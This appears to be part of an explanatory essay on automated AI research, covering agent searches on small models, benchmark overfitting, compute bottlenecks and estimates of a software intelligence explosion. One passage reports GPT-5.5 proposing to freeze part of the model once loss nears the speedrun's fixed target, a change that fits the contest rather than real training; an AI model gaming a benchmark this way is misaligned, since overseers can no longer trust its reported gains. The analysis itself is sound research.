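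The models were worse at anticipating failure. Shortly before a run failed, they rated it as more likely to fail than a healthy run about 73% of the time (chance is 50%), and this fell to between 61% and 67% when they predicted further ahead. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it used the same criterion that defined many of them.

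Zhao and colleagues didn't include human forecasters, so their results can't show whether these models have better or worse judgment than experienced researchers. They also tested predictions of how a run will continue at its own size, which is a different problem from predicting how an idea will behave in a model a thousand times larger. The results give some reasons to expect the second problem to be harder.

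One reason is that the models' judgment depended on similar examples. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the three most similar past runs cut its error by 39% when they came from a database of 1,726 runs but by only 10% when they came from a database of 17, because the larger database was more likely to contain a close match. Giving models tools to search the literature and run code helped little. A separate predictor, trained on past runs, scored 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same group of experiments and 0.28 when it didn't. A laboratory preparing its largest run yet has no past run of that size to compare it with.

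Researchers can also draw the wrong lessons from small models. A slightly wrong learning rate ruins most results in models with a few million parameters, but this is less true of larger models. Someone who trains only small models may therefore favour a design that is easy to tune over one that would do better at scale.

Theory can sometimes correct judgments drawn from experiments by identifying a mechanism. In 2019, a study of translation models favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better with plenty of training data. The following year, Ruibin Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Its advantage is largest in deep models, which take the most compute to test. The analysis largely settled a question that experiments had left open for nearly three years.

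## AI agents that search for improvements on small models

Several groups have let AI agents run experiments, rather than only predict the results as in the forecasting tests above. The agent edits a small model's training code, trains the model, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. These searches have produced savings, but almost all came from tuning settings or combining known methods. Few groups report retesting their gains on a larger model.

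### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, the best-known of these agent systems, in March 2026. It searches for improvements to nanochat, his open-source code for training small language models on one machine with eight H100s. The main measure is how long the machine takes to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks.

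According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* adds that the search used a 12-layer model, the larger model had 24 layers, and training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

In nanochat, the number of layers also determines the model's width and the length of training. A 12-layer test takes about five minutes on eight H100s, so the two-hour run used about 24 times as much compute. The retest is the clearest evidence of transfer from any of these searches, but the larger run used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 12 million times less than the largest training runs. The retest also applied all 20 changes together, so some may have stopped helping at 24 layers while others made up for it.

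Most of the changes corrected settings in Karpathy's code. The newsletter lists a missing scaling factor in QK-normalization, an overly cautious attention window, and poor choices of starting values, optimizer settings and weight decay. A patient person might have found many of these problems. As in the optimizer comparisons, a poorly tuned baseline makes gains look larger. Shortly before the search, a switch to a different training data set had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, a larger reduction than all 20 changes achieved together.

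Some critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search over settings and designs. He replied that a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments, which those methods couldn't do. But in *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), an online discussion started by the user hopechong, he accepted that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in another project, and the time fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. The agent also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, but the best ideas in that round came from people.

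### New forms of attention

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents worked on a more open problem. Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of storing data for every earlier token as ordinary attention does. It ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that the team calls state of the art. The best improved on DeltaNet, an existing linear design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a well-known human design, did.

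*ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same counts and reports that Mamba2 gained 0.34 points over DeltaNet, so the best new design gained about one point. The 105 designs had beaten DeltaNet in a verification phase, and the team chose five of them for validation at larger scale, which makes ASI-Arch one of the few searches with a planned retest. A gain in points can't be converted into compute saved, and beating DeltaNet is a weaker test than beating the best ordinary Transformer.

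The agents' success may also reflect the choice of problem. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that earlier designs each changed only one or two choices and left a large space unexplored. Improvements are easier to find there than in a recipe that many people have already optimized.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a recipe of that kind. It is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

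METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records set in the contest by March 2026. Four of them list an AI agent as a contributor alongside a person. The changes in these four records included faster low-level code, a higher minimum learning rate and a better way to spread training over several chips. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none of their core ideas originated in the contest. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. METR found these records similar to recent human ones, but the number of failed attempts and the amount of compute used are unknown.

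The contest has produced at least one idea that transferred to very large models. Muon, which was invented by people rather than agents, began as a speedrun record, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cites it as an innovation that benefits from scale, but the comparisons described earlier show no clear growth in its gain as models get larger, and a roughly constant gain was enough for it to transfer.

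Much of the progress on this kind of task also reduces training time rather than FLOP. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware became 707 times faster after 2019. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or roughly 30 to 40 times over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 would come from doing the arithmetic faster.

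In July, METR (2026) ran six agents on the speedrun, starting from record 78 (85.56 seconds). Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went to experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. After the repeat runs, GPT-5.5 still had a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

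| Change | Agent | Estimated gain | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer training steps, with a larger share at the end on long sequences | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | FLOP, through tuning |
| Shorter attention window in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | about 0.6% | FLOP, through tuning |
| Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | FLOP, through a known method |
| Faster loading of training data | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Time only |

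METR's estimates of the gains from Opus 4.8's individual changes sum to about 2%, but the total gain was 1.5% when METR reran the result. For GPT-5.5, the estimates sum to about 1.7%, against 1%. Noise, interactions between changes, or both could explain the difference. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

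METR also compared the agents with people, estimating from interviews that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. By that measure, Opus 4.8 was as cost-effective as people up to about $3,300 of spending and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300, after which people were more cost-effective. If a 1% improvement by a person costs only $1,000, both limits fall below $200, so the comparison depends heavily on a rough estimate.

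### Cutting the number of steps

Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for autonomous research, used a version of the contest that counts training steps and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026), two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 H200 hours, or at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Their best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

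That recipe combined optimizer ideas that people had published, some of them during the experiment. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used eight H200s for up to eight days, without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut this by 17% to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the latest human claim of 2,600. The next best model reached 2,920. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale.

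These results look far better than those of *NanoGPT-Bench*, in which coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their compute tuning hyperparameters. But the two tests differ in what agents may change and how long they have. According to Prime Intellect, *NanoGPT-Bench* gave agents about 2.7 days and compared them with five months of human work. Prime Intellect also picked the best of at least three attempts for most models, and two attempts by the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day.

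Cutting steps by 17% may also cut compute by less than 17%. This version of the contest sets no time limit, so an agent can choose an optimizer that does more arithmetic in each step. As with Muon, a method that does better on equal data can still do worse on training time.

| Search | Model | Experiments | Gain | Retest on a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, first round | 12 layers | 700 | 11% less time, at 24 layers | Yes, with about 24 times the compute |
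| ASI-Arch | Linear attention models | 1,773 | About 1 point over DeltaNet | Yes, for five designs |
| METR, best agent | 124 million parameters | Hundreds of variants | 1.5% less time | None reported |
| Prime Intellect, May | 124 million parameters | About 10,000 | 2% fewer steps than the human record | None reported |
| Prime Intellect, August | 124 million parameters | 153 agent runs, each with many experiments | 17% fewer steps than the baseline | None reported |

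### How a search overfits to its benchmark

An agent that tries many variants will find some that beat the baseline by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that no variant helps and each measured training time has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of 10 variants will look about 0.5% faster than the baseline, and the best of 650 about 0.9% faster. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's experiment, and its real gain was only about 1%.

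Averaging eight runs of each variant would reduce the false gain from 0.9% to about 0.3%. Rerunning only the winner with new random starting values removes the bias that luck introduced, because those runs had no part in choosing it. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average loss over eight runs beats the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Even so, an agent that submitted 700 recipes whose true average loss equaled the target would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

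Repeated runs don't remove the other kinds of overfitting, because every run uses the same validation text, model size, hardware and target. GPT-5.5, for example, proposed to stop updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest but is useless in a run without a fixed target. The maintainer rejected the change as brittle, though he considered freezing parts of a model late in training a reasonable technique.

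Short tests favour changes that help early in training. In the discussion of Karpathy's system, one participant asked how a five-minute run could show that a change doesn't worsen the final result. Small batches caused this problem in the reinforcement learning experiments above.

A gain can also depend on the rest of the recipe. In the August experiment, Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced an earlier record, because a new normalization had made them useless. In May, removing components one at a time and retuning saved about 20 steps, because some components had become harmful. A component that can stop helping when another part changes at the same model size may also stop helping in a model a thousand times larger.

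A search that keeps only immediate improvements can also discard good ideas. In the first round of the May experiment, the agents did not always retune the learning rate before testing new optimizers. Prime Intellect says they may have dropped SOAP, an optimizer that uses more information about the gradients, too early. The record recipe in the last round used SOAP for part of the model. In the August experiment, weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single run.

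Testing the best changes on a series of increasingly large models would catch many of these errors. nanochat already requires changes to work at every depth, and Karpathy expects large developers to have agents tune small models and then move the best ideas to larger ones.

### What developers say about their own systems

Developers report much larger effects on their own research. METR's July note collects several of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview increased the amount of code its staff merged by a factor of eight, and the document it published with the model includes a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold. Four of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

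METR advises great caution about the productivity estimates and notes that more code is hard to translate into more research progress. The figures also don't show whether the ideas behind the code came from small or large runs. An agent could write most of the code for an experiment while people choose the idea and decide whether to try it at scale.

The developers' standard tests of automated research are smaller than most of the searches above. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic has its models optimize the training of a small model on CPUs alone. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the NanoGPT speedrun, using a single H100 for less than a day. At full speed, the H100 would perform at most about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, less than one five-millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

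## Whether experiment compute limits automated research

If AI systems could do all of a laboratory's research, labor would become nearly unlimited while the supply of chips stayed the same. Estimates of how much this would speed up progress range from hardly at all to more than a hundredfold. The estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how far small experiments can replace large ones, so scale-dependent gains matter here.

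### The returns to research

Most models of a software intelligence explosion depend on one parameter, the returns to research, r. When total research effort to date, S, doubles, compute efficiency, A, grows by a factor of 2^r:

A ∝ S^r

If AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency A lets a developer run twice as many of them on the same chips, then research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. The growth rate of accumulated effort S is therefore proportional to S^(r-1). As effort accumulates, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because in the second case new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows.

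Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, while with r = 0.7 it takes about 35% longer.

When growth is steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, the number of staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The table assumes effort grew 2.5-fold a year and uses efficiency growth rates from earlier sections.

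| Estimate of yearly efficiency gain | Gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess, including all training after pretraining | 10 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| New recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 0.5 |
| Scale-invariant changes only | 1.1 | 0.1 |

These values are rough because the rates cover different periods and the staff figure covers only a few companies. But the choice of rate clearly moves r across the threshold.

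In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that published estimates of r are close to 1 and need two corrections. They are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, which he now thinks is too slow. They are also based on the assumption that all the improvement came from research effort, although much of it may have come from using a few old inventions in larger runs. The first correction raises r and the second lowers it. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but not impossible.

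The table counts only people as research effort, but experiments also take compute. An automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds. If compute is fixed, only the remaining third of the effort can grow, so the effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. With the growth rates in that summary, even Ho's tenfold yearly gain would give effective returns of only about 0.7. The two-thirds weight is an assumption, and it holds only if labor can partly replace compute at a constant rate.

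### Whether labor can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits the pace of research however much labor a laboratory adds. For this second case, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates a maximum speedup of 2^(σ/(1-σ)) if labor and compute matter equally today.

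| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Maximum speedup with unlimited labor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Estimates for other industries mostly imply a maximum speedup between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI has cited a value of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would cap the speedup at about 6 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ directly for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They inferred σ from how much more compute a firm buys per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

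The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labor and compute are easy to substitute for each other. A 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead firms to use about 28% more compute per researcher.

Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of FLOP. The number of such experiments a firm can run is

E = x · K_res/K_train

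where K_res is the firm's research compute, K_train is the compute of its training runs, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the final run, x is 1,000. In this version σ was -0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

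The same history supports different conclusions depending on whether compute is measured in FLOPs or in near-frontier experiments. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms responded by using far more compute per researcher, which suggests that they can substitute compute for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and compute still took a growing share of spending. This suggests that firms couldn't easily replace experiments with more research labor.

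Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They report that their checks give qualitatively similar results, but one check lowers the baseline below 1.

| Version | σ, counting FLOP | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | -0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | -0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | -0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | -0.13 |

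A σ of 0.89 would still allow a speedup of about 300 under the ceiling formula, so this change matters less than it seems. The gap between the two columns matters much more because a σ of zero allows no speedup.

The data are too weak to choose between the columns. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity the second version is about. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits so well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using a different ratio would change σ only if that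 ratio varied over the decade.

Scale dependence enters through x. If x stays constant, it does not affect whether an explosion is possible. If automated researchers could keep raising x by learning the same things from ever smaller runs, E would grow without any new chips. Marin's 300-fold extrapolation gives some support for this, but it was not accurate enough to choose between nearly equal recipes.

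### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, for a 900-fold increase in labor. Compute would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

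| Researcher | Speedup in overall progress | Speedup from doing experiments at smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 | More than from fixing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 15 to 20% |

Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. With a 900-fold increase in labor, the formula behind the ceilings above gives speedups of 2 to 20 when σ is between about 0.5 and 0.93. Their answers therefore imply that labor and compute are complements, but the range includes both severe and mild bottlenecks.

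The last column, on the ability to replace large experiments with small ones, shows the widest disagreement, with answers ranging from 5% to a factor of 10. Scale-dependent gains make this ability less useful. One researcher warned that some techniques, such as generative adversarial networks (a method for producing images), may fail at small scale but work at large scale. The interviewers recruited all five researchers through their own professional networks and think they represent researchers who expect fast progress, so their caution about compute is notable. The interviews predate o1 and the recent agents.

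### Slow and fast companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that automating AI research would speed it up greatly. They compare three companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute (enough to run 10 million H100 chips for a year). An ordinary future AI company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. A slow company has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and one week to work. An automated company has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best people today, and the equivalent of 50 years to work.

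Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the ordinary company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. They argue that if losing that much labor slows progress tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a small gain from the automated company has to explain why extra labor stops helping at roughly the level today's companies happen to have.

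Companies may already balance their spending on staff and compute, which could explain why a large cut to either would slow research more than a large increase in one would speed it up. Similarly, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its crop, but one with a hundred times as much gains little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, and neither staff nor compute has become useless.

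This reply works if the relevant input is FLOP, but much less well if it is the number of near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with research compute. Scale-dependent gains make the second measure more plausible, since each increase in run size changes which experiments are informative. The thought experiment is still a good reason to doubt that research has reached its maximum speed, but it can't establish a factor of 20.

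### Getting by with smaller experiments

Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks argues that estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The article cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one.

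A more specific argument against a compute limit is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability on the same chips. A sceptic would answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of these. The article replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

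Scale dependence weakens that reply. If much of the measured progress came from old inventions whose gains grew with compute, progress could have stayed fast even as the discovery of new ones slowed. Checking whether progress at fixed compute held steady would test this, but the available measurements are averages over six or eight years, which can't show a slowdown.

The better argument is that research can progress by several routes, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Many past ideas, most clearly the Transformer, worked in small runs before they helped in large ones. Automated researchers could test far more ideas at small scale, fit scaling laws to all of them, and use large runs only for the few whose trends look best. Researchers in the interviews said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so automation would speed these up most.

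Better data is another way to make progress with limited compute. An agent can test a new set of training examples by training a small model with and without it, and Ho suggests that better reinforcement learning environments alone might lead to an explosion. One interviewed researcher said that fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a particular purpose, uses little compute and is limited more by talent. Another proposed having large teams of AI systems work on hard problems and training the next model on their combined output. But like other small experiments, these tests may not predict results at larger scale. The advantage of a strict web filter shrinks with scale, and Lourie and colleagues found that small experiments are of limited use for predicting the effect of new data.

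Researchers might also find many scale-invariant gains, which would need few large runs to confirm. Ho doubts this, asking why people haven't found them already. An explosion of five orders of magnitude also looks hard to reach this way. It would take about 120 improvements of 1.1 times each, even if they all multiplied, and the component changes above mostly did not multiply. The agents that searched small models found gains of 1% to 17% over days or weeks, mainly by adjusting settings.

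The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought's article gives a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, consider a smaller effect. They think an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

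### Measuring the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, r;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

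The simple model at the start of this section assumes that the last two multiply to 1. Cunningham and colleagues instead calibrate them with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that acceleration sustains itself if each point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising.

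Both figures are uncertain. The 9% is a rough calculation from reported productivity gains, which METR has elsewhere advised treating with great caution. The 15% threshold depends on the returns to research, so it would be too low if some of the gains attributed to research in the calibration came from larger runs. Halving the returns would double the threshold to 30%.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two parts and AI systems can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, eliminating one would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Ideas whose gains appear only in large runs take some of the most compute to check, so slow progress on them could come to limit overall gains.

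*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. When this number exceeds 1, improvements amplify one another across generations of models. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, so the recent pace of AI progress alone can't show whether the number exceeds 1.

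### How scale dependence cuts both ways

In its article on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that the history of gains from these algorithms could make fast progress at fixed compute either less or more likely. It could be less likely because efficiency at 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8, and future progress may resemble the past.

Scale-dependent gains could make an intelligence explosion more likely, because each increase in compute would make new ideas useful, whereas scale-invariant gains come from the same set of ideas at every scale. Larger runs would also make the new ideas easier to recognize, since their gains grow with scale and eventually exceed any advantage the old method gets from careful tuning. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find at scales nobody has reached. If an explosion began when training runs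 used 10^32 FLOP, automated researchers might find many algorithms that are of no use at 10^27.

The second case is much more speculative. The article supports it with analogies, such as the large difference in ability between humans and other primates, whose brains are similar but smaller. Unknown pools could also contain less than the known ones, so the argument adds uncertainty in both directions. The argument also concerns an explosion that follows a large increase in compute, so the slower historical rate is more relevant evidence for a laboratory that automates its research with the chips it already has.

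### Limits on training runs

Governments could try to slow AI development by limiting the size of training runs, restricting research on algorithms, or both. A proposed international agreement that Forethought discusses would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also recommend restricting research because they assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken the cap. Forethought argues that if most efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap would weaken more slowly than they assume and research restrictions would be less necessary.

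The table shows how long it would be before a 10^24 FLOP run could match a model trained today with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, if each yearly gain from the earlier table continued under a cap.

| Yearly efficiency gain at fixed compute | Years until the capped run catches up |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 1.9 | 10 |
| 1.57 | 14 |
| 1.1 (scale-invariant changes only) | about 65 |

The rate of 1.9 includes the switch to the Transformer, which developers can make only once, so 14 years is probably a better estimate than 10. But the slower rates come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap, and they leave out reinforcement learning. Ho notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute barely grew. If that continued, a cap would weaken sooner.

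Barnett's catalogue is evidence against relying on a compute cap, because about half of its innovations took no more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train. He projects that all the published experiments behind a typical 2028 innovation will together need only about 10^24 FLOP, so capping each run at that amount would not restrict most such research.

However, Barnett counts the innovations that researchers could still find, whereas Forethought asks how much compute those innovations would save under a cap. Researchers could keep finding new methods in small runs while the cap kept them from using those methods at the scale where they save the most. The cap would then weaken slowly. It would weaken faster if the new methods worked just as well in small runs, or if developers improved models mainly through better data.

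AI 2040, a proposal that Forethought cites, takes the opposite approach. It would increase training runs from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to fail because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods easy to notice, just as even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today.

The mixture-of-experts gain grows 1.26-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a method with a gain of only 1.1 at 10^26 FLOP, too small to stand out from noise and tuning, improved at the same rate, its gain at 10^32 FLOP would be about 4.4, large enough to show up even in a careless comparison. A method with a constant gain of 1.1 would be as hard to notice in 2035 as it is now, so restrictions on research would work better against scale-invariant improvements than against scale-dependent ones.
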